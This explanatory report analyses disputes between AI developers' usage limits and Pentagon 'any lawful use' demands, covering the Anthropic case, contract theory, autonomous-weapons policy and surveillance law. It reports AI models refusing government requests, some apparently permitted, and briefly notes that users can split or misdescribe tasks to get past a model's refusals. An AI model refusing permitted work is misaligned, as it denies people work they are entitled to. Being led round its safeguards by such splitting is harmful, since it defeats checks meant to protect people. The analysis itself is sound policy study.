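# Conflicts between AI companies' safety limits and national security demands

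## The three parties and what each wants

Military and intelligence agencies use AI models that private companies developed mainly for civilian customers, and some of those companies forbid certain uses. A conflict arises when an agency wants a lawful use that the developer forbids. One began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) was negotiating to put Claude, a model made by Anthropic, on a new platform for its whole workforce. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) outlines the events, and neither side disputes that outline. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous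 warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits and a supplier may not add its own, but no statute settled which side should prevail.

The dispute was over two kinds of contract language, which conflict wherever a developer forbids a legal use of its model. A usage policy lists what the developer's customers may not do with the model. An "any lawful use" clause, which officials also write as "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes", lets the government use the model for any legal purpose, regardless of the developer's policy.

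A usage policy is only a promise by the customer. Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy that covered Pentagon work, and it could not directly see how the military used Claude. Developers also use technical safeguards: they train models to refuse some requests, and they can add software that screens what users type. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, came with a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

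### What the models do in defence work

Older military AI usually did one job, such as identifying objects in drone footage. A general-purpose model learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and can summarise, translate, write code or work through a plan, as the user asks. With access to other software, it can also act as an agent, carrying out a series of steps without waiting for instructions at each one.

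In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. In analysis, the model reads more reports and foreign-language documents than a team of people could, and drafts an assessment. In planning, it compares courses of action and checks how much fuel, transport or time each would need. In cyber operations, it looks for software flaws, which an operator can then repair or exploit.

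Targeting support comes closest to the use of force. Claude runs on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data platform. *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement scholar Tillipman (2026), recounts Washington Post reporting that Claude was generating proposed targets there for the US campaign in Iran. A model that proposes targets for people to consider differs from a fully autonomous weapon, which Amodei defines as one that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Much of the argument between companies and governments concerns uses that fall between these two.

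Most use is more routine. Pentagon staff use chatbots for planning, policy, logistics and administrative papers (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*), including tasks such as filling out travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). But the same model can serve both the travel office and the targeting cell, so developers try to set limits by use rather than by product.

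Governments buy these models because they did not pay to develop the technology. Federal money developed many earlier military technologies, but commercial firms fund and advance most AI for civilian markets, as Bowne (2023) points out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. Bowne, a lawyer in the US armed forces, surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI firms and found that they consider the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its purchasing rules. The Pentagon wants to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into the industry.

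Federal agencies most commonly buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The seller's terms therefore come with the product, which partly explains how a document written for the general public could end up governing soldiers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the resulting exposure, in which a vendor can narrow what a military is able to do by changing its policy, updating its model or withdrawing its service.

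### What the government wants

The Pentagon wants to use the best commercial models throughout the organisation, quickly and without giving suppliers a veto. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as part of what it called a "commercial-first approach", to develop agents for work ranging from combat and intelligence to office administration. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, so the four together committed the Pentagon to less than $800 million. Anthropic's was a two-year prototype agreement of a type not covered by the main federal purchasing rules, which leaves the parties to negotiate most of their own safeguards.

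On 9 December 2025 the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give some three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to several companies' models. Google's Gemini was the first. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told staff to use the tools every day. Constantin (2026) put the number of daily users at 1.5 million by June 2026, and in September Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week. Because one figure is daily and the other weekly, they show little about growth over the summer. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. Officials had planned to add Claude too, until the dispute with Anthropic stopped them. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, though Hegseth plans for the platform to reach every level of classification.

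The demand about contract terms comes from the AI strategy memorandum that Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any Pentagon contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that phrase as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model trained to refuse a lawful request also limits a lawful application. That reading is reasonable, and it makes the order much broader than a change to standard contract language.

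Most of the memorandum argues for speed. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far a model does what its makers and users intend. He wants new models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, because the Pentagon cannot work with ones that are "months or years old". One of his seven priority projects is to build agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The urgency stems from a belief that the department started late. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) notes that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research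 and engineering, has said the department historically made too little use of AI. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a critical legal commentary, objects that the power to waive rules is growing while retirements and job cuts reduce the purchasing staff who would have to use it wisely.

Hegseth offered hardly any argument for the clause itself in the memorandum, but officials supplied one later. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said that terms such as "mass surveillance" leave a large grey area, and that the military cannot negotiate each use with a company or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. The worry about unexpected blocking has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although that agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked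 with the government to fix the problem. Hegseth also objected on principle, telling Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. Unlike a company's board, an elected government answers to voters and courts for its wars.

The developers largely concede the government's authority over military uses of AI. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* says that democratic institutions, not a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. Both companies still limit how their models can be used.

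### Why developers set limits, and how they loosened them

The first reason is that the models make mistakes. They can give answers that diverge from what their makers intended or that repeat errors in the training data, and these mistakes are more dangerous when the models act with little supervision. Amodei gave this reason for opposing the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's systems are "simply not reliable enough", and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them.

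Fear of abuse is a different kind of reason, because better models make it stronger. US agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei worries that AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for the whole population. A more accurate model would do this better, so tests showing that the systems work could in principle justify lifting the limit on weapons but not the limit on surveillance.

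Developers also want to keep their employees and customers. Axios reported unease among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI signed an agreement, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Tillipman credits that backlash, rather than any legal review, with the amendments OpenAI then made to its agreement.

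Companies do not face these pressures equally. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the public terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek as of November 2025. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had provisions against developing weapons, or against surveillance and law enforcement uses.

Even the stricter policies have loosened since 2024. Until 10 January of that year, OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses by name. It then removed the phrase but kept a ban on developing or using weapons, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The company said it wanted a clearer policy and room for some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told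 The Intercept that the new wording replaced safety with legal compliance, and that models prone to bias and fabrication would add to civilian casualties.

In June 2024, Anthropic wrote exceptions into its contracts so that selected agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. It said at the time that its other restrictions still applied, including those on weapons and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its policy for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations. Meta's acceptable use policy barred military uses of its Llama models, but the company made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for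 weapons in February 2025. Axios reported that by early 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon's unclassified work.

OpenAI and Anthropic set strict rules for the public but negotiate terms with government agencies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still forbid the development, procurement or use of weapons, as well as national security uses that the company has not approved. Approved partners can obtain exceptions case by case. Under its principles, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", but it does not rule out offensive operations or targeting. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company weighs before it tailors terms for an agency, including whether the model suits the task, what legal powers the agency has, and how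 much independent oversight it faces. Both companies are judging how far a government can be trusted, which governments are not used to from a supplier.

### Where the law stands

The law is a party to these disputes only in that both sides appeal to it. Most of the relevant rules don't specifically address the use of general-purpose AI models in national security operations. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restrict how US agencies collect information about people. Procurement rules mainly govern how officials buy a product, and much less how they use it afterwards.

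Suppose an analyst asks a model to combine purchased location records with browsing histories and list everyone who attended a protest. The model is not a weapon, the agency needed no warrant to buy the data, and the software contract was signed long ago. The executive branch has rules on intelligence work, but it writes them itself. The clearest written prohibition on the request may well be the developer's usage policy, and a contract clause allowing any lawful use would remove it. The Pentagon considers that appropriate because it thinks Congress should fill gaps in the law. Amodei replies that such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

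In the meantime, contracts have set the rules. Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract" and thinks it inadequate, because an agreement binds only those who signed it and the public has no part in writing it. Still, the Pentagon is the federal government's largest buyer of technology, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) describes how the terms it demands can become de facto rules well outside the military. Those terms also let the government decide first what "lawful" means, and a supplier that disagrees can usually seek a remedy only after the operation is over.

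## Five questions for analysing a conflict

When contracts set the rules, disputes that look alike can depend on different issues. Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons. Yet Tillipman recounts that on 27 February 2026 the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic and within hours had a deal with OpenAI. Five questions help identify where such cases differ. They organise the cases and have no legal standing. The third and fifth borrow from economics.

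1. What exactly does the limit forbid?
2. Where does the limit sit: in the contract, the model's training, the safety stack or the place of deployment?
3. Who decides in a case that nobody foresaw?
4. Does any law already settle the use?
5. What can each side do if the other refuses?

### The wording of the limit

The reach of a limit depends on its qualifiers, which news reports leave out when they use broad labels such as "surveillance" or "autonomous weapons". Anthropic's ban covers mass surveillance of Americans, so it doesn't cover watching a single suspect or watching foreigners. The amended terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rule out using its system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance. Tillipman points out that, unless the contract defines surveillance, an agency could read this wording as leaving room for information about Americans that turns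 up as a by-product of a broader task. Limits on weapons have the same difficulty. If a model ranks targets and an officer has thirty seconds to approve each one, a human is involved, but perhaps only minimally.

Some limits restrict who can use a service rather than what they can use it for. Under OpenAI's terms, for instance, the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before using the company's services at all.

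A practical test is to write down one use that the limit clearly forbids, one that it clearly allows, and one that reasonable people would dispute. The conflict is about substance if the two sides disagree about the first use, and about who decides if they disagree only about the third. It also helps to ask how much of the agency's current work the limit affects. Anthropic says that neither of the uses it refused had ever been part of its Pentagon contracts, so the immediate loss to the military was small, however important the principle was.

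### Where the limit sits

A contract term gives the developer grounds to protest, claim a breach or end the agreement, but it cannot stop a use as it happens. The developer also has to find out about the breach first, which it usually can't do on a classified network. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its challenge to the Pentagon, the company can influence Claude only before a partner deploys it for military operations. After that, the agency's own users, supervisors and auditors are the ones in a position to notice a breach. Where a model reaches the agency inside another company's platform, as Claude does through Palantir, the developer's rights may depend on its commercial agreement with that company.

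A model trained to refuse a request will also refuse it on a classified network, even when nobody from the developer is watching. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But a model relies mainly on the text it is given, so it may be unable to tell whether a list of names will be used to rescue hostages or round up dissidents. A user can also misdescribe a task or split it into harmless-looking pieces. In other cases, the model can refuse work that its developer would have allowed.

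Outsiders know little about what the military versions refuse. Anthropic trains its general models on a published document it calls a constitution, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this document does not govern military deployments. The government can learn more because it tests each model before using it operationally and can discover at least some of the refusals during testing.

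The safety stack is the set of technical safeguards around a model: refusal training, classifiers that screen requests, and monitoring. Unlike refusal training, classifiers and monitoring need someone to run them. Classifiers can block a request as it arrives, and their operator can see what they catch and update them without retraining the model. OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack for the Pentagon and keeps "full discretion" over it.

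For an agency, a safeguard that the supplier can change overnight is itself a risk. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* therefore proposes that the state should be able to freeze a version or go back to an earlier one. The contract may also not settle which term prevails if a safeguard blocks a lawful use. Washington Technology raised this question about OpenAI's safety stack, and the clauses OpenAI has published do not resolve it.

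Another question is where the model runs. A developer can refuse edge deployment, where the model runs on a device in the field, such as a drone, instead of in a data centre. This rules out some uses without anyone having to read prompts. OpenAI relies heavily on this restriction, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment. That is true of a drone that must keep working after an enemy jams its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still steer a weapon while the link holds, or choose the targets the day before. Keeping a model in the cloud also does nothing to prevent surveillance, which is done in data centres.

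OpenAI also has employees with security clearances work alongside the government as a check. They may see things the company otherwise would not, but they could not lawfully describe a classified operation to colleagues who lack clearance. The people who decide whether to end the contract may therefore never learn of a breach that these employees notice.

### Who decides the unforeseen case

Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves out some of the things that may happen, as practically every real contract does. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights, which cover everything else. Suppose a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies, then wants a second run that the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to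 print it. Grossman and Hart define ownership as this control over every aspect of an asset that the contract has not given away. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrow the definition to the power to exclude other people from the asset.

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates the consequences with an example. A company builds a power plant next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, the ash content turns out to matter. The contract allows the mine to deliver ashy coal, and the mine can charge a high price for anything cleaner because the plant has no other mine nearby. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company that expects it may build the plant at an equal distance from several mines, or buy the mine outright. Buying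 also has a drawback, because the mine's manager, now an employee who needs permission, has less reason to look for improvements.

In the formal model, two firms sign a contract, invest in the relationship, and only later choose the actions that the contract could not specify. Each owner controls the actions that concern its own assets, but the firms can renegotiate at no cost once they know what has happened, so they always reach an efficient decision. Ownership changes how they divide the gain, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand.

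A military that plans around one company's model is in a similar position to the power plant, but the dispute is more about permission than price. The key issue is the residual right of decision, which is the right to decide in cases that the contract did not foresee or settle. Such a case could arise if a person approves a list of targets and a commander then wants the model to reassign drones among them as the battle changes, with nobody approving each strike.

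Under a usage policy that bans lethal autonomous warfare, the developer decides what the ban covers, since it wrote the phrase and can grant exceptions. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon decides, because the only question is whether the use is lawful, and the Pentagon's lawyers answer that first. Under a statute requiring, for example, "meaningful human control" of weapons, judges would interpret the words if a case ever reached them, and Congress could rewrite the words if it disliked the result. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether their contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation already under way.

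Who holds the right at first depends on how the government buys the product. In an ordinary commercial purchase the seller holds it, while the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements left this to negotiation. According to Washington Technology, an agency that orders from the General Services Administration's government-wide schedule inherits the terms that office negotiated and generally cannot override them.

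A developer's formal rights may also differ from its actual control. By Hart and Moore's test, a developer that serves its model from its own cloud has real control because it can cut off the customer's access. Once the model is installed on a classified network, the agency holds that control instead. This weakens but does not refute the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic held a veto over operations, because an agency that wants each new model within weeks of its release will soon need the developer again. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He argues that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

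The theory gives the government some support. Hart and two colleagues concluded that private provision makes sense for rubbish collection but not for the army, because a contractor uses whatever the contract leaves open to save money at the expense of quality. This argument only partly applies to a developer that forbids a use, because the developer is giving up revenue.

The approach also faces a theoretical objection. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that fully rational parties could do without ownership by writing a procedure into the contract: one side makes a claim, the other may challenge it, and whoever turns out to be wrong pays a fine. Hart accepts the logic but knows of no real contract that works this way. A simpler procedure, such as a joint panel for disputed uses, would at least avoid letting one side decide every unforeseen case. The Pentagon plans a working group with AI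 developers, but OpenAI describes it as a forum for dialogue and doesn't mention any power to make decisions.

### What the law already settles

If a statute forbids a use, a clause allowing "any lawful use" excludes it too, and the developer's own ban adds only a remedy, though that can be useful. OpenAI generally could not sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, as Washington Technology notes, but it could claim a breach of a contract that repeats the constitutional rule. Most of the serious conflicts arise over uses that no law forbids, where the developer's limit is the only restriction.

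It helps to ask who made a legal limit and who could quickly remove it. The executive branch wrote many of the rules that matter for itself. For example, the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, without asking Congress, and the terms of a contract that refers only to "applicable" policy may then change too. A developer can try to write the contract so that the version in force at signing continues to apply, as OpenAI says it has done.

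### If the other side refuses

The government has many ordinary powers over a supplier, and Anthropic listed them for the court to show that the Pentagon had not needed an extraordinary one. An agency can end a contract for its own convenience, or for cause after a breach. It can order changes within the contract's general scope, or negotiate a subcontractor's removal. It can deny future awards to a company it judges not "responsible", and in extreme cases suspend or debar it.

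The developer can decline to sign, withhold later versions, end the agreement if its terms allow, sue, or argue in public. Under the main purchasing rules, a contractor in a dispute must normally keep working and claim money afterwards. Tillipman explains that under a prototype agreement, a contractor has only the remedies it negotiated.

Whether either side should use these powers depends on what it gets if the talks fail. The numbers below are illustrative rather than measured, and each side's figures are on its own scale.

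| Outcome | Value to the government | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer drops the limit | 100 | 200 − 300 = −100 |
| The government accepts the limit | 90, less any cost in other contracts | 200 |
| The talks fail | 70 − 10 = 60 | 0, less any other business lost |

Suppose the government values unrestricted use at 100 and restricted use at 90, because the forbidden uses are a small part of what it wants. The next supplier's model is worth 70 to it, minus 10 for the work of getting new security approvals, rebuilding software and retraining staff. Accepting the limit is therefore worth 30 more than switching. The government should accept unless doing so would lose it more than 30 in other contracts, for example because every other supplier then asks for its own limits. An agency can therefore reasonably refuse a ban on something it doesn't plan to do.

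The developer would earn 200 from the deal but counts dropping the limit as a loss of 300, because doing so would violate its convictions and drive away staff and customers. Accepting the deal on those terms would leave it 100 worse off than having no deal, so it refuses.

Now suppose that refusing also puts 1,000 of the developer's other business at risk. If *p* is the chance of losing that business, refusing costs 1,000 × *p* on average, while giving in costs 100. The developer refuses only when it puts *p* below 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is 50 and it refuses; at 20 per cent, the expected loss is 200 and it gives in. The threat may therefore work without the government ever carrying it out. A developer that expects a court to block the punishment will assign *p* a lower value.

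The value of the government's fallback can change a lot. If the rival's model improves from 70 to 85, the government will accept a loss of only 15 in other contracts before it switches suppliers. In the middle of a military campaign, switching might lose the government 50 instead of 10. That would lower the fallback to 20 and give the government a strong reason either to accept the limit or to force the supplier to continue. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready. Anthropic had promised to help with a smooth move to another provider if the Pentagon dropped it. Such a promise reduces a supplier's leverage by making it easier to replace, but it also weakens the case for forcing it to continue.

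*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* suggests that, before any dispute begins, an agency ask of every system whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. An agency can secure its supply by holding the model's weights, the numbers that a developer produces by training. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding openly released weights controls the technology on its own terms, since no supplier can take them back. He also notes that the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came mostly from Chinese institutions, which makes them an awkward choice for the Pentagon.

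Among other simplifications, the example treats the deal as a single event. Grossman and Hart do the same, though they acknowledge that repeated dealings may change the incentives. A developer that gives in once can expect another demand. A government that punishes one supplier may frighten the rest into signing terms that serve neither side. Washington Technology raises this concern about the Anthropic case.

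The example also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but its researchers can protest or leave, and its managers can only guess how many would. It holds the rival's offer fixed at 70, although rivals adjust their terms to win the business. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling staff that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to promise the government whatever it wanted. Finally, each side in the example knows its own figures and can guess the other's, but in real negotiations both have reason to bluff.

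### How a conflict can end

The parties may agree on a contract that includes the limit, omits it, or is worded so that each side can present it as a success. OpenAI's agreement combines the phrase "all lawful purposes" with a list of things the company says it will not support.

A general rule sets the terms for all suppliers at once. Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract is an attempt to create such a rule. This approach appeals to a government that fears other suppliers will cite any exception it grants to one. Congress could also write a general rule, which might instead favour the developers' limits.

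In a withdrawal, one side leaves and the other doesn't try to stop it. The best-known case is Google's exit from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google later returned to classified work, so a withdrawal is not always permanent.

Compulsion means using legal power to make a developer supply or change its model against its will. The obvious difficulty is that an unwilling developer may do poor work. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* argues that the government might be able to force Anthropic to train a new model, but not a good one, because the company would be unlikely to assign its best researchers. Hart likewise argues that buying the coal mine achieves little if only the old manager can run it.

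Exclusion goes beyond ending the disputed contract and bars the developer from other business. The main instrument in the Anthropic case was a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the measures announced with the designation also forbade defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

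A court can decide whether an exclusion or an order stands, but its ruling will not create the agreement the parties failed to reach. Anthropic conceded this in its brief, writing that if the two sides could not agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together".

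## What the law covers in operational use and what it leaves open

Some laws apply to operational use, meaning the use of a model in actual military or intelligence work. The law of armed conflict covers every strike, whatever software helped to plan it, and several statutes restrict what US agencies may collect or keep about Americans. The gaps these laws leave differ from one area to the next.

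### Autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not.

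The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require anyone to approve each strike. A commander who sets the area, the hours and the kind of target, then releases a weapon that finds its own targets within those limits, may have exercised enough judgment. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revised directive doesn't contain it either. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, a Pentagon official cites the directive to support the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be true in practice, but the directive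 doesn't require it.

The testing requirements are more concrete. The armed services must test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an adversary that adapts. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get the operator's input before continuing. After software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work. Operators must be able to switch off a weapon that uses AI if it behaves in unintended ways.

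Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects rather than people, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

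In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the standard of human judgment or the armed services' separate duty to conduct a legal review. The whole directive is policy, not statute, so the Pentagon can replace it without a vote in Congress. The fiscal 2024 defence act does require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of the directive too. A Senate committee's draft of the next defence act would put the standard and the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

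On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a national security memorandum known as NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise its directive on autonomous weapons and required a review every year after that. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggested that the order could signal a major change. But Michael Horowitz, the former official who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields,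 though he also saw an opportunity for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

#### How much "appropriate" settles

The directive's central standard, an "appropriate" level of human judgment, is vague, and the US government has defended the vagueness. American diplomats said in a 2016 statement, recounted by Just Security, that the right level varies with the setting. They have a point, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while officers planning a strike on a building may have days. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive leaves unclear what level is appropriate and who decides. In practice the Pentagon decides, and it is also the organisation that wants to use the weapon. Human Rights Watch also noticed that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official said the change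 was not intentional.

The definitions are also unclear in borderline cases. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, it is uncertain whether they are still engaging a group that a person selected. If they are not, they have become autonomous weapons mid-mission, without the senior review that such weapons require.

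The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. A general-purpose language model that sorts intelligence and proposes targets for people to approve probably isn't a weapon system, so it probably doesn't need the senior review. The directive would cover software built into a weapon to rank targets, but according to Just Security, it is unclear whether it covers AI agents that plan and carry out parts of an operation. The Pentagon therefore has a detailed policy on the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support, but a much less detailed one on targeting support, which the military already uses.

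A policy also needs people to apply it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported that the Pentagon's AI projects, some of which were weapons for recognising targets, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). As of February, the office that oversees those guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

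### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict binds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever tools they use. They may attack only combatants and military objectives. They must call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is what they think it is. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, the treaty that sets out these duties most fully, but it accepts the core duties as binding customary law.

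These rules apply to targeting support, which Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover. An officer who approves a strike because a model ranked the target highly has the same duty to verify the target as one who worked from paper files. Early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility. NOTUS cites reports that the data was out of date. The people who planned the strike had a duty to check that data, whether or not a model handled it.

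The law is much less specific about how officers must check targets. If a model proposes 200 targets and ten are wrong, officers must do what is feasible to find the errors, but no treaty sets a minimum time for checking each target or a maximum error rate for the software. A commander under fire can argue that circumstances allowed only a brief check. The military's own investigators and courts do most of the enforcement, usually after the harm has occurred. A developer that bans a use because its model is unreliable is setting an accuracy standard in advance, which the law of armed conflict does not do.

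### What surveillance law restricts

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a judge's warrant to search someone's home or read their messages. The protection is weaker for information people have given to a business. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or in the numbers they dial, so the government could obtain both without a warrant.

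The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covers electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States. To wiretap an American there, an agency must generally persuade a special court that the person is probably an agent of a foreign power. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies target foreigners abroad without a court order for each one. The agencies also obtain messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners.

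Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work that the 1978 act does not cover, especially collection abroad. Agencies may collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved, and they must use the least intrusive method feasible. A president can amend the order without Congress's approval.

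None of the three defines "mass surveillance", and all of them concentrate on how an agency obtains information. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who had consulted a national security lawyer, says that an agency may not set out to gather Americans' communications in bulk. But it may keep those it picks up incidentally while pursuing foreign targets, and then search them for particular people. The post also says that after the attacks of September 2001, government lawyers claimed that the president had inherent power to collect phone and internet records in bulk without warrants. Congress did not end the bulk collection of phone records until 2015. In the meantime, a contract allowing "any lawful use" would have followed the government's view that that collection was lawful.

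### Profiles from purchased data

Suppose one of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies buys a year of records for a large American city from a data broker that has removed the names, then asks a model for a list of protesters. Before listing anyone, the model has to work out who each person is and build a profile of them.

| Step | Legal position | What a model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the records | Lawful without a warrant in the government's view; disputed for location data | Bulk data becomes more useful, so there is more reason to buy it |
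| Store them | Allowed under procedures that the attorney general has approved | Little |
| Put a name to each phone | No statute specifically forbids it; disputed where it reveals a person's movements over time | Software can do it for everyone, where analysts could do it for a few |
| Infer religion, health and politics | Few rules cover inferences as such | The model can draw on context, without keywords |
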